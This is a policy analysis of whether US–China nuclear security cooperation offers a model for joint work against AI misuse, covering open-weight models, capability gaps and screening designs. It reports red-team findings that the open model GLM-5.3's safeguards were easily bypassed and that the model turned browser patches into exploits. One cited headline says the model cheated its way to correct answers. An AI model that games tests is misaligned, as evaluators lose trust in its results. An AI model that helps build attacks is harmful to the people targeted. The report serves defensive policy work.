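Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Developers use such tests partly to find out whether a model would help someone build a weapon, so the exchange could be useful against terrorists. But Bessent presented the dialogue as a way to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and the second aim concerns the two governments' fear of each other.

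On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The presidents still met for about an hour.

Accounts of what they agreed on AI differ:

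- Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported.
- Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on precautions for AI, according to Sputnik Türkiye's *ABD Başkanı Trump* (2026), from a Russian state news service. He did not list them.
- Xinhua's account has Xi urging the two countries to guard against security risks and keep AI under human control, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) noted. It does not record a specific agreement on military decisions.

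If Bessent was right, the two countries have extended the Lima commitment from nuclear weapons to military decisions in general. That would be a large step, but there is no joint text, so the claim depends on his description. The commitment would also restrain only the two armed forces, not terrorists. Trump was still speaking against global rules for AI on the day of the meeting, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

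It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place as a separate meeting. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the exchange. They were more open about trade. Their new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November and planned an early session on farm goods, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

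In early December 2026, the AI dialogue had no published work plan, and there was no public sign that the incident channel was operating. Trump and Xi expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

### How far the nuclear work had got at the same age

The AI talks are three years old counting from Biden's agreement with Xi, or about six and a half months old counting from Trump's. The table compares them with the nuclear programmes, counting each from its first agreement.

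| Work | First agreement | After about seven months | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container Security Initiative | October 2002 | Nothing signed; a declaration followed at nine months | Operating in Shanghai and Shenzhen |
| Radiation screening at Yangshan | September 2005 | Memorandum signed; technical talks under way | Technical talks finished; no system in operation |
| Reactor conversion | 2009 | Terms still under negotiation | Agreement signed, with $1.7 million from the United States; no reactor converted |
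| Beijing centre | April 2010 | Nothing signed; a memorandum followed at nine months | Funding agreed; construction not started |
| AI talks under Biden, then Trump | November 2023 | One meeting, in Geneva | Dialogue and channel announced |
| AI talks under Trump alone | May 2026 | Dialogue and channel announced | Not yet reached |

Trump's talks are not obviously slow, since the port programme and the Beijing centre each took nine months to produce a signed document. On the same timetable, an AI agreement would appear in about February 2027. The comparison at three years is much less favourable, because by then every nuclear programme had a signed agreement that named the responsible institutions and gave them specific tasks, even where nothing had been built. The change of US president explains part of the delay in AI, though the nuclear work with China continued when Barack Obama replaced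 George W. Bush.

The choice of agencies may matter more than the pace of the talks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* argues that the talks need agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise further work. Without them, it argues, "leader-level endorsement produces a channel rather than a process". Nuclear security cooperation supports this argument. Presidents approved the Beijing nuclear security centre, but NNSA and the China Atomic Energy Authority had the laboratories and staff to decide what to put in it. Neither government has publicly assigned a technical agency a comparable role in the AI talks.

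### Whether officials have cited the nuclear programmes

No American or Chinese official appears to have publicly cited the nuclear security programmes as a model for AI. In May 2026 a senior American official compared the proposed channel with existing channels between the two countries. Some observers likened it to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. A hotline helps two governments that fear each other avoid war, whereas the port monitors and reactor conversions protected both countries from terrorists.

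Officials may be silent about the nuclear work partly because NNSA officials, who know it best, have no announced role in the AI talks, and trade negotiators have little reason to know about it. American officials might also hesitate to praise joint work with a Chinese nuclear industry that the US government has restricted for years.

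## How controlling fissile material differs from controlling AI models

A terrorist needs uranium or plutonium to build a nuclear weapon, but needs no comparable single ingredient to misuse AI. AI does depend on some scarce things, and experience with nuclear security is most useful where a terrorist or criminal would need them.

In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese participant in an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI, thinks the system that kept nuclear weapons from non-state actors would not work for AI, because AI is cheap to use, easy to reproduce and already spread throughout business. Zheng describes three parts of the nuclear system. Governments strictly controlled the materials and technology. Export controls and conventions made each state responsible for the companies, institutes and people under its jurisdiction. The major powers also agreed that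 nuclear terrorism was unacceptable.

The duties on states and the shared norm look easier to transfer to AI than the control of materials. Neither Washington nor Beijing defends terrorists who use AI, and a duty like the one in Resolution 1540 could cover them. But a duty to protect nuclear material is meaningful because a state can count the material and lock it up. A government can't do this with the copies of a publicly available file, so a promise to keep the file from criminals would mean little. The argument for using nuclear cooperation as a precedent therefore depends mostly on whether anything in AI can be controlled as uranium is.

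### Scarce material and copied files

An AI model consists largely of weights, which are numbers the developer sets by training the model on data. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers and lets customers send requests. Anyone can download, copy and run the weights of an open-weight model.

An open-weight model with a trillion one-byte weights would be a one-terabyte file, which a connection of one gigabit per second could transfer in about two and a quarter hours. The sender would still have the original, and the recipient could pass on any number of copies. By contrast, a thief who takes a kilogram of highly enriched uranium (HEU) can sell it only once, and the theft leaves the owner a kilogram short, which an inspector can notice.

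The scarce resources in AI are the hardware and skill needed to train a leading model. Kyle Chan of Brookings points out that American and Chinese companies develop the vast majority of the top models, and that the most powerful computing clusters are concentrated in the same two countries. Very few organisations can train such a model, just as very few can enrich uranium. But terrorists who can't enrich uranium would have to steal or buy fissile material, while those who can't train a model can legally download one.

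A gang that obtained an AI model would still need computers to run it. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is too large to run locally in practice, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, which summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. The gang would probably have to rent computers, and the company renting them out could check its customers. However, renting is cheap and many companies offer it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best systems within a year. Hardware limits may therefore delay a new ability from reaching ordinary computers by up to a year.

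### Finding a model and taking it back

Michael O'Hanlon, also of Brookings, argues that AI and microbiology will be harder to regulate than nuclear technology because computers and biological laboratories lack large, distinctive physical footprints. He notes that governments have struggled to find a way to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. A port monitor can detect neutrons from plutonium in a container, but a private disk holding a copy of an AI model emits nothing that would distinguish it from a disk holding other files.

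Training leaves physical evidence, because it takes large numbers of advanced chips in data centres that use a great deal of electricity. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, suggest that the United States and China could verify each other's commitments on AI by tracking computing power. This would help each government see what the other was building, much as safeguards inspections do, but it would not reveal a gang running a downloaded model on a few rented machines.

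Developers can monitor the use of closed models more closely than customs officers could monitor containers. Every request passes through the developer's computers, so the company can look for signs of an attack, ban the user, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. Like the officers at Yangshan, it will face false alarms, and some attackers will disguise what they are doing. But it can switch off a closed model in a day, whereas Ghana's old reactor core waited almost a year to leave the country.

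Once a model's weights are public, nobody can recall them. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer then permanently loses the ability to monitor users or withdraw the model. Users can also remove the safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai). Simple techniques bypassed its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. The techniques never worked on the safeguarded versions of Claude, which is made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic.

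Anthropic competes with Zhipu and was partly evaluating its own product, but other testers also met little resistance. GLM-5.3 refused none of the 13 attack scenarios from the security company Irregular, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that Kimi K3 did not object when American and British government testers had it help them develop attacks.

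### How far open models are behind

If governments can control closed models but not open ones, it matters a great deal how long open models take to catch up. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates an average gap of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Edwards and Emberson took the open model with the highest score on an index that combines many tests. They measured the gap between that day and the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better.

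Their standard for deciding that an open model had caught up was lenient. To allow for uncertainty, they recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. The gap grows to six months if the open model's score has to be higher outright.

The true gap between open and closed models may be larger still, because open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, and companies sometimes keep their best closed models unreleased. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the website LessWrong, concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warned that outside companies sometimes run open models badly, which could make private tests understate the models' abilities.

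AISI looked only at cyber skills. In July 2026 it compared models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and found that GLM-5.2, an open model from June, performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. It also ran models ten times each on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in this attack as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

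These simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results do not show how well a model would do against a well-protected company. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the real gap could be slightly smaller. Still, no open model it tested had yet matched Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, two closed models that were far better at cyberattacks than earlier ones.

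Several other groups have made estimates. Lyptus Research used 291 cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. Lee and Barry (2026) used a cyber version of Epoch AI's index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate, from 3 December. It uses a different general index and counts the days since a public closed model first reached the open model's score.

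| Source | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated cyberattacks | Almost 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Cyber tasks | 5.7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |

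The gap can also disappear on a particular task. In November the Israeli company A Security tested how well models found flaws that it had planted in web applications. Two Chinese open models matched or beat five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. A Security ran the models inside its own product and included none from Anthropic. But it built the applications for the test, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Memorisation has been a problem in other tests. In one set, Irregular found that remembered code contributed to about 80 percent of the successful GLM-5.3 runs it examined.

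A gap of four to seven months is a reasonable estimate for cyberattacks, and none of these figures should be applied to biology.

### What a delay is worth

The kilogram of highly enriched uranium removed from Accra in 2017 has not returned. A joint limit on closed AI models, by contrast, would only delay access to a dangerous ability until open models caught up. Suppose a new closed model can break into hospital networks without expert help, and the United States and China make their companies block that use. Once an open model can do the same thing some months later, the limit would no longer keep the ability from anyone.

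Suppose also that hospitals need six months to repair their systems. The table shows how long they would be exposed. The repair time and the 18 months in the last row are invented for illustration.

| What the two governments limit | Criminals get the ability after | Hospitals are exposed for |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 months | 6 months |
| Closed models only, with open models 2 months behind | 2 months | 4 months |
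| Closed models only, with open models 4 months behind | 4 months | 2 months |
| Closed models only, with open models 7 months behind | 7 months | 0 months |
| Closed and open models, with developers in other countries 18 months behind | 18 months | 0 months |

The difference between four and seven months therefore matters a lot if defenders need about six. If hospitals needed two years, they would be exposed for some time even in the last row. The limit would also fail early if someone stole a closed model's weights, which would have the same effect as publishing them.

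Both governments would have to limit open models. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Chinese and was 93 days behind the closed models on Raschka's measure, while the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If only Washington had stopped open releases, criminals could still have downloaded the Chinese model, so the delay before they got comparable capabilities would have remained 93 days. Stopping only Chinese releases would have lengthened that delay to 177 days, assuming that American developers did not rely on Chinese models to make progress. Only a joint limit could have extended it beyond 177 days.

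A short delay can still be useful if defenders act during it. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months later, Fasano and colleagues judged that models with similar abilities had arrived, citing GLM-5.3 as their example. They may have overstated how close GLM-5.3 was to Mythos Preview, since it completed only three of Irregular's 13 scenarios, although this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. Some of the vulnerabilities the defenders found may also still have been unrepaired when GLM-5.3 came out.

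### How much a model helps an attacker

Keeping a model from terrorists is worthwhile only if the model would make them more dangerous. This is fairly easy to believe for cyberattacks, because the program a model writes can be the attack itself. It is harder to believe for biological weapons, because someone still has to do the laboratory work.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models now outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory procedures and working out why an experiment failed. These tests measure knowledge, so they do not show that a beginner with a model could carry out the work.

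A randomised trial published in February 2026 had beginners in a real laboratory attempt tasks resembling the steps needed to make a virus. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, while the other had only the internet. The group with AI was not significantly more likely to finish the whole sequence, but so few people in either group finished it that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. Models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025, and there appears to be no similar published trial with newer ones.

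The trial is a good reason to doubt that AI had made biological weapons easy to produce by 2025, but it is a poor guide to what AI could do in 2027. It also suggests that the physical work remains an obstacle, which governments could use to stop attackers. O'Hanlon proposes screening people who seek advanced tools for making DNA and RNA. This is probably the closest equivalent to guarding uranium, because attackers need these physical tools whichever AI model they have. Screening is still the weaker control, because a virus, unlike uranium, can multiply.

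### Civilian users and private owners

The reactor conversions worked because low-enriched fuel could supply the neutrons that Ghana and Nigeria needed. An AI model's ability to find software flaws has no obvious substitute of this kind, because defenders who want to repair a flaw and attackers who want to exploit it must both search for it first.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, suffered a cyberattack in 2026. It tried to use leading closed models to respond, but their safeguards blocked its requests, so it used a Chinese open model instead, according to @IT. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* identifies the model as GLM-5.2. A ban on such models would have left Hugging Face worse off. The best answer is to give trusted defenders fuller access to closed models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but a company under attack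 may not have that access.

Uranium has a convenient dividing line at 20 percent enrichment, but AI has no equivalent, partly because a model's ability depends on how much computing the user pays for. Lyptus Research found that GPT-5.3 Codex could handle cyber tasks that take a person about 3 hours when it was limited to two million tokens (small pieces of text), and tasks of more than 10 hours when it was limited to ten million. Regulators who based a rule on the lower result would have badly underestimated the model.

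The Chinese government or bodies it controlled owned the reactors, laboratories and ports in the Chinese programmes, but private companies own most of the leading AI models, and many other companies depend on them. @IT cites an estimate that Chinese models' share of corporate use on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, rose from 4.5 percent in early 2025 to 63 percent in the first week of July 2026. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, but the trend shows that a sudden restriction could affect many businesses.

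These businesses can resist restrictions. In late July the White House suggested that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models, which it said were made by illicitly copying the abilities of American ones. The head of the chip company Nvidia published a letter opposing restrictions on open models, and 235 companies had signed it by the end of that week. The Next Web reported in August that the White House's voluntary framework for checking models for cyber risks did not cover open models. So far, Washington has been more willing to restrict open models because of competition with China than because of terrorism.

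Control is possible under private ownership, since private companies run American nuclear power stations under government security rules. AI may even be easier to control than fissile material in one respect, because few companies can train the most capable models and most of them are in China and the United States. The two governments could cover most of the risk from new models by regulating perhaps a few dozen developers. The main obstacle is that some companies in both countries profit from publishing their models' weights.

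### What sharing a defence reveals

Explaining how to delay thieves in a vault reveals very little about how to build a bomb, but explaining how to fix a software flaw can show attackers where it is. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave the model GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. For six Firefox releases, the model turned the fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

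AI safeguards have a similar problem. If a developer tells a rival exactly how its filters recognise a request for help with a weapon, and the description leaks, attackers learn what to avoid. A test of whether a model knows how to make a dangerous virus may itself contain dangerous information. Sharing also carries a commercial risk, because methods that make a model follow instructions reliably also make it a better product. Brundage and Werner accept that safety and capability are "deeply intertwined" in AI, but reply that the same was true of nuclear technology.

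Their reply is persuasive up to a point. American and Chinese specialists taught each other how to account for plutonium without revealing how much was in any weapons store. AI developers can similarly share how they check customers, how they respond to an attack and how often their safeguards fail, while keeping the exact filters and test questions private. Irregular did this when it published GLM-5.3's results and advised companies to monitor the model's reasoning as well as its actions. Withholding sensitive details will be harder with software flaws, because defenders need those details to fix them.

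Open weights make one kind of checking easier. NNSA could not check the scanning data from Shanghai, but Irregular could test the GLM-5.3 files that Zhipu had released publicly. American and Chinese officials could examine each other's open models in the same way without asking permission.

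## Joint work on AI misuse modelled on the nuclear programmes

American and Chinese officials could reuse several ideas from the nuclear programmes, even though AI has no uranium to secure. The port screening, the reactor conversions, the Beijing centre and Resolution 1540 each suggest a different kind of joint work against criminals and terrorists. Experts in both countries have published proposals for some of this work. The nuclear record helps fill in practical details, such as who would pay and how anyone would know if the work failed.

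### The published proposals

In the essays on non-state actors that Brookings published, Kyle Chan suggests that the two governments:

- agree on common safety guidelines for AI models, including limits on help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons
- share information about people who have tried to misuse AI, such as what they asked for and what they seemed to want
- set up emergency channels, partly because an attacker could make an attack on one country look as if it came from the other

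The guidelines are meant to stop what Chan calls "safety arbitrage", in which a criminal refused by one country's AI services turns to the other's. The governments have since agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, which covers part of the third suggestion.

Chan made the plan more modest before the May 2026 summit. In the interview by Hass and Chan, the guidelines are explicitly nonbinding and the information sharing is "limited". The Brookings essay had included sharing information about the individuals or groups possibly behind an attempt, but the interview mentions only categories of threat actors. Governments would find this easier to accept, although categories would give police little help in finding a suspect.

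Qi Haotian, a Chinese participant in the same unofficial dialogue, sets three conditions for success. The work should address specific dangers, such as AI-assisted hacking of hospitals, and leave political values aside. It should proceed in small, separate steps. It should leave room for ordinary uses of AI, especially in poorer countries. Qi would start with similar basic safeguards in both countries, a few technical exchanges between regulators and research institutes, and unofficial discussions of hypothetical crises.

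The nuclear programmes mostly began small, with one port and one prototype reactor. Small steps don't always lead to larger ones, though, and Yangshan was the only port in mainland China to join Megaports.

Camp and Bachman wrote *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) for Sandia, the American laboratory that had helped design the security system at the Beijing centre. They counted at least eight unofficial or semi-official US–China dialogues on AI since 2022 and found that most participants had foreign policy or military backgrounds. They wanted more engineers and company staff to take part, and offered Sandia's Cooperative Monitoring Center as a neutral host. The Center has brought rival countries' scientists together since 1994.

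More engineers would help, but Chinese participants are unlikely to regard Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, as neutral. The month the report came out, an American law also began to bar most Chinese citizens from the laboratory's non-public areas. Camp and Bachman preferred that official talks cover military rather than commercial uses of AI, because the Trump administration did not want new burdens on American companies. But military uses are a subject for arms control, and governments can do little about criminals who misuse commercial models without involving the companies that make them.

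The table matches four possible designs to the nuclear programmes. Entries marked "extrapolated" are inferences from the nuclear record that these experts have not proposed.

| Design | Nuclear model | Origin | Who would pay and run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common screening rules | Container screening at Chinese ports | Chan's guidelines; operating details extrapolated | AI companies, each supervised by its own government |
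| Open models that are harder to misuse | Reactor conversions | Extrapolated | Each government for its own country's models; both for the tests |
| Shared testing and training centre | Beijing Center of Excellence | Extrapolated, building on Xiao's working group and the Sandia report | Both governments, in equal shares |
| Duty on every state | Resolution 1540 | Extrapolated, but close to Zheng Lefeng's proposals | Each state, with help for poorer ones |

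### Common rules for screening requests

In Shanghai, American officers could ask for an inspection, but only Chinese customs could open a container. Under a similar arrangement for AI, American and Chinese companies would each check their own services for the same kinds of dangerous requests. Neither government would read messages from the other country's users.

The rules would have to say which requests count as dangerous and how a company must respond, for example by refusing, checking who the customer is, or telling the police. Xiao has suggested material for a first draft, including voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities that use AI and a list of protected kinds of infrastructure. The rules could also cover tests before a model goes on sale. In a November 2026 article for the Chinese news organisation Caixin, Gilad Abiri named what developers must do before release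 as the next subject worth discussing.

Companies would pay for the screening, and much of the cost would come from false alarms. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day, 1,000 of them dangerous. Its filter catches 95 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand. Staff would face about 101,000 alarms a day, of which 950 would be real. If each took five minutes to check, the company would need more than 1,000 people working eight-hour days.

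Customs officers dealt with this problem by checking the shipping documents before opening anything. An AI company could similarly run a slower automatic check on every alarm before anyone reviewed it. If that check cleared 98 percent of false alarms and kept 95 percent of real ones, about 30 people could review the rest, but nearly 100 dangerous requests a day would get past the two filters. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why companies would resist a rule that made them examine every alarm by hand.

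The two governments would exchange their rules, the number of requests companies had refused, and descriptions of new methods of misuse. Chan would also include examples of prompts and the models' answers, from which companies could remove personal details. Tips about a particular gang should go from one country's police to the other's, as they already do in drug cases.

Each side could check the other more easily than NNSA could check Yangshan, where China kept the scanning data. If each government let the other's testers open accounts on its country's AI services, the testers could send requests that look dangerous but are harmless, and count the refusals. A service that blocked 190 of 200 requests in March and only 150 in June would have a problem. Companies might train their filters to recognise the test, so the testers would need to change the requests each time.

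In the first year, the governments could choose one subject, such as attacks on hospitals, each name an agency and run one round of tests together. They could also hold a drill on the incident channel using Chan's example of a disguised attack. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked who would sit at each end of the line and what would count as an incident. A drill would force officials to answer both questions. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis, and regular drills would be one way to form it.

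Common rules would do nothing about open-weight models, which a criminal can run without sending any company a request.

### Open models that are harder to misuse

Engineers removed the reactors' bomb-grade fuel while preserving their ability to produce neutrons. The AI counterpart would be an open-weight model that remains useful to biologists but cannot help someone make a dangerous virus, even if that person tries to remove its safeguards.

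This is unlikely to be as reliable as changing a reactor's fuel, since researchers have easily bypassed the safeguards of a leading Chinese open model. American and Chinese engineers could test leaving the most dangerous biological information out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. This method would not suit cyberattacks, because defenders need the same skills as attackers.

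The conversions had a clear standard of success, because the new core had to fit the old space and match the old reactivity. A joint AI project would need one too. Suppose a model correctly answers 80 percent of ordinary biology questions and 60 percent of a set of dangerous ones, and a modification lowers those scores to 79 and 20 percent. A second team then spends a week retraining the model to recover what it lost. If the score on the dangerous questions rises only to 25 percent, the modification works fairly well, but if it rises to 58 percent, the modification would barely slow down a competent attacker.

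Funding could follow the 2010 agreement, in which the United States paid for a test facility and China agreed to pay for converting its own reactors. Each government would pay to modify models from its own country, and the two would share the cost of the tests. The companies would keep control of their designs, as the China Institute of Atomic Energy did. Governments might still have to pay companies to take part, since a safer model could cost more to train without attracting more customers.

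The two sides would exchange test methods and scores, but not training data or dangerous test questions. Outsiders could check a finished model, but the main tests must come before release because nobody can recall an open model. For the same reason, older, unmodified models would stay in circulation, so the project would only begin to matter once new models were much more capable than these.

For the first year, each country could pick a small, older open model that contains no valuable secrets. An American and a Chinese laboratory would each modify their own country's model and then attack the other's. They should aim for a method that works on many models, because any particular model would be long out of date if the work took the five and a half years that passed between the reactor bargain and the first converted reactor.

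For cyberattacks, repairing the software that criminals attack would be more promising. Brundage and Werner suggest that the US government pay to fix flaws in open-source code on a large scale, as a sign that it is not racing recklessly towards an AI war with China. Companies in both countries use much of the same code, so the two governments could divide the work. They would have to agree on when to publish each repair, to help attackers as little as possible.

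### A shared centre for testing and training

At the Beijing centre, guards practised on a copy of a nuclear site, where mistakes did no harm. An AI centre could have a copy of a hospital's computer network, where staff from both countries would practise stopping an attack carried out by an AI model. They could also use the copy to measure how dangerous new models are.

The venue would probably have to be in a third country or online. Xiao favours such venues because Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet, and some fear that taking part could harm their careers or make later travel difficult. Wen Ho Lee's case suggests the fear is reasonable. Xiao also wants a joint technical working group that meets regularly to discuss how to test models, classify risks and report incidents. The group could start without a building, and its work would show whether the governments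 needed one.

Splitting the cost of a centre abroad would be less straightforward than it was in Beijing, where China paid almost two-thirds of the cost of a centre that would mainly train Chinese staff. The obvious choice would be equal shares. If each government supplied its own computers and trainers, neither would have to send much money abroad.

Course materials, test results and accounts of past attacks would be fairly safe to share, unlike maps of real hospital networks or details of unrepaired flaws. Both sides would also need to agree on vocabulary, which took the computer security instructors in Beijing a lot of time. They could start with the glossary of AI terms that the Brookings–Tsinghua University dialogue has been publishing, which Camp and Bachman single out as particularly useful.

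A good first-year project would copy the nuclear laboratories' round robin, in which 31 teams measured identical pellets. American and Chinese testers could give the same open model the same 100 harmless tasks. If the Americans found that it completed 60 and the Chinese found 45, they would compare methods, since one team may have let the model use more computing power. The project would cost little and reveal no secrets. The two governments cannot sensibly agree on a danger threshold until their testers get similar results.

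An AI centre should measure more than attendance, which is all the published figures for the Beijing centre show. Each government could stage unannounced mock attacks on hospitals in its own territory, including some that had sent staff for training and similar ones that had not. If the trained hospitals took as long as the others to notice the intruder, the courses would need to change. The two governments would share only the averages.

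### A duty on every state

The United States and China make most of the leading models, but criminal gangs can operate from anywhere. Zheng Lefeng, another contributor to the Brookings essays, therefore considers cooperation between the two countries necessary but far from sufficient. Zheng wants them to agree on limits, win wider support for those limits, and then use the United Nations to clarify what each state must do to prevent misuse.

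Zheng would work through two existing UN bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither can bind every UN member, as the Security Council unusually did with Resolution 1540. A binding resolution on AI would go further than Zheng's proposal and would need Britain, France and Russia not to veto it.

Such a resolution could require each state to:

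- make it a crime to use AI to prepare a mass-casualty attack or to disable essential services
- make companies protect the weights of their most dangerous closed models from theft
- help other states investigate, through a contact point that answers within a fixed time

It should not require states to keep publicly available models away from criminals, because no government could do so.

Each state would pay for its own police and regulators. Many could afford little, and Qi points out that some developing countries are especially exposed to cybercrime and have little capacity to respond. Richer countries would need to help, as they did when they paid for detectors and training at foreign ports.

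States would send the UN a yearly report. Reports under Resolution 1540 were often too general to reassure anyone, so the AI reports should include numbers. If a state received 40 requests for help and answered ten, other governments would know that something was wrong without seeing details of any case. But the figures would not show whether a state had acted on the requests it answered.

The General Assembly's record on AI gives some reason for hope. In March 2024 the United States sponsored the Assembly's first resolution on AI, with China among the 123 co-sponsors, and that July it supported a Chinese resolution on access to the technology, as Camp and Bachman describe. But those resolutions imposed no legal duties, and the present US administration opposes global rules for AI, so a Security Council resolution within a year is very unlikely. The two governments could instead accept the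 duties themselves in parallel statements, name their contact points and invite other countries to join.

### Would sharing reveal too much?

A critic could object that any useful exchange would show a rival how good the other side's models are or how it watches for attackers. The Cox committee made a similar complaint about the laboratory exchanges of the 1990s. Some supporters of AI talks strengthen this objection. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials value the talks partly for the insight they offer into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials who read this would have good reason to disclose less in the talks.

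The nuclear record is a partial answer to the objection. China kept its scanning data and military sites closed, but the two countries still screened containers and replaced reactor fuel. Nobody has shown that the approved exchanges leaked a warhead design, although American visitors brought home information about China's test site. This supports sharing within strict limits, even though those limits made the joint work harder to check.

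The nuclear precedent offers less help with AI filters and tests, because these lose much of their value if the details leak, and companies may want to keep them from competitors. The screening rules and the comparison of test results involve the least risk, because neither requires a company to explain how its filter works.

### What if a government is behind the misuse?

American officials have cited reports of cyberattacks that used Chinese AI tools, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Anyone can download many of those tools, so their use does not show that the Chinese government was involved. China is also suspicious of American AI. Xiao recounts that its national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, after which the Chinese company Alibaba banned its staff from using the model.

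If one government secretly supported an attacker, a tip from the other would alert it that the attacker had been noticed. An emergency channel would not help much either, because a guilty government can deny responsibility as easily as an innocent one.

The nuclear programmes never faced this problem directly, because neither country suspected the other of helping terrorists to get a bomb. The programmes continued after the United States charged five Chinese officers with hacking in 2014, but they were not meant to prevent hacking. The closest parallel, the American and Russian effort to remove Syria's chemical weapons, is discouraging, because Russia ended up protecting its ally.

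The critics are right that the precedent is not reassuring on this point. The governments can reduce the danger by starting with crimes that neither is likely to sponsor, such as fraud against ordinary people or attempts to make a contagious virus. Common screening would also be safer than sharing tips, because a filter can block a request without identifying the sender. The cooperation would not cover state-backed hacking, which may be hard to distinguish from criminal hacking.

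### Would China use the talks to weaken export controls?

China may well try. Chan told Hass that he expected Xi to seek limits on American efforts to hold back Chinese AI. Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue, a commitment that would mostly constrain Washington. The setting also encourages bargaining. China's Commerce Ministry confirmed that the first AI dialogue took place within the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that officials were using the same framework to prepare another round for 27 November. No results of that round appear to have been published.

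The United States made a similar bargain in the 1990s, when it approved reactor sales to China after China agreed to end nuclear cooperation with Iran. Whether such a trade is wise depends on what each side gives up, and a vague promise to prevent misuse would be a poor return for advanced chips.

But nuclear security work, at least on projects already under way, did not depend on relaxed export controls. The conversion in Nigeria went ahead after the export restrictions of October 2018. The presidents also met in Shenzhen despite new American controls on AI chips, although CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists those controls among the strains on the relationship.

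The record is less clear on whether new work can start under such restrictions. After 2018 the two governments did not agree on any large nuclear security project, and nobody outside them knows whether the export policy was the reason. Washington could lower the risk by moving the work on misuse out of the trade talks and giving it to technical agencies, which cannot offer access to chips as a concession.

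### Can cooperation work without enforcement?

War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the new dialogue and incident channel have no means of enforcement or verification. It describes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other and avoid accidents. Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future."

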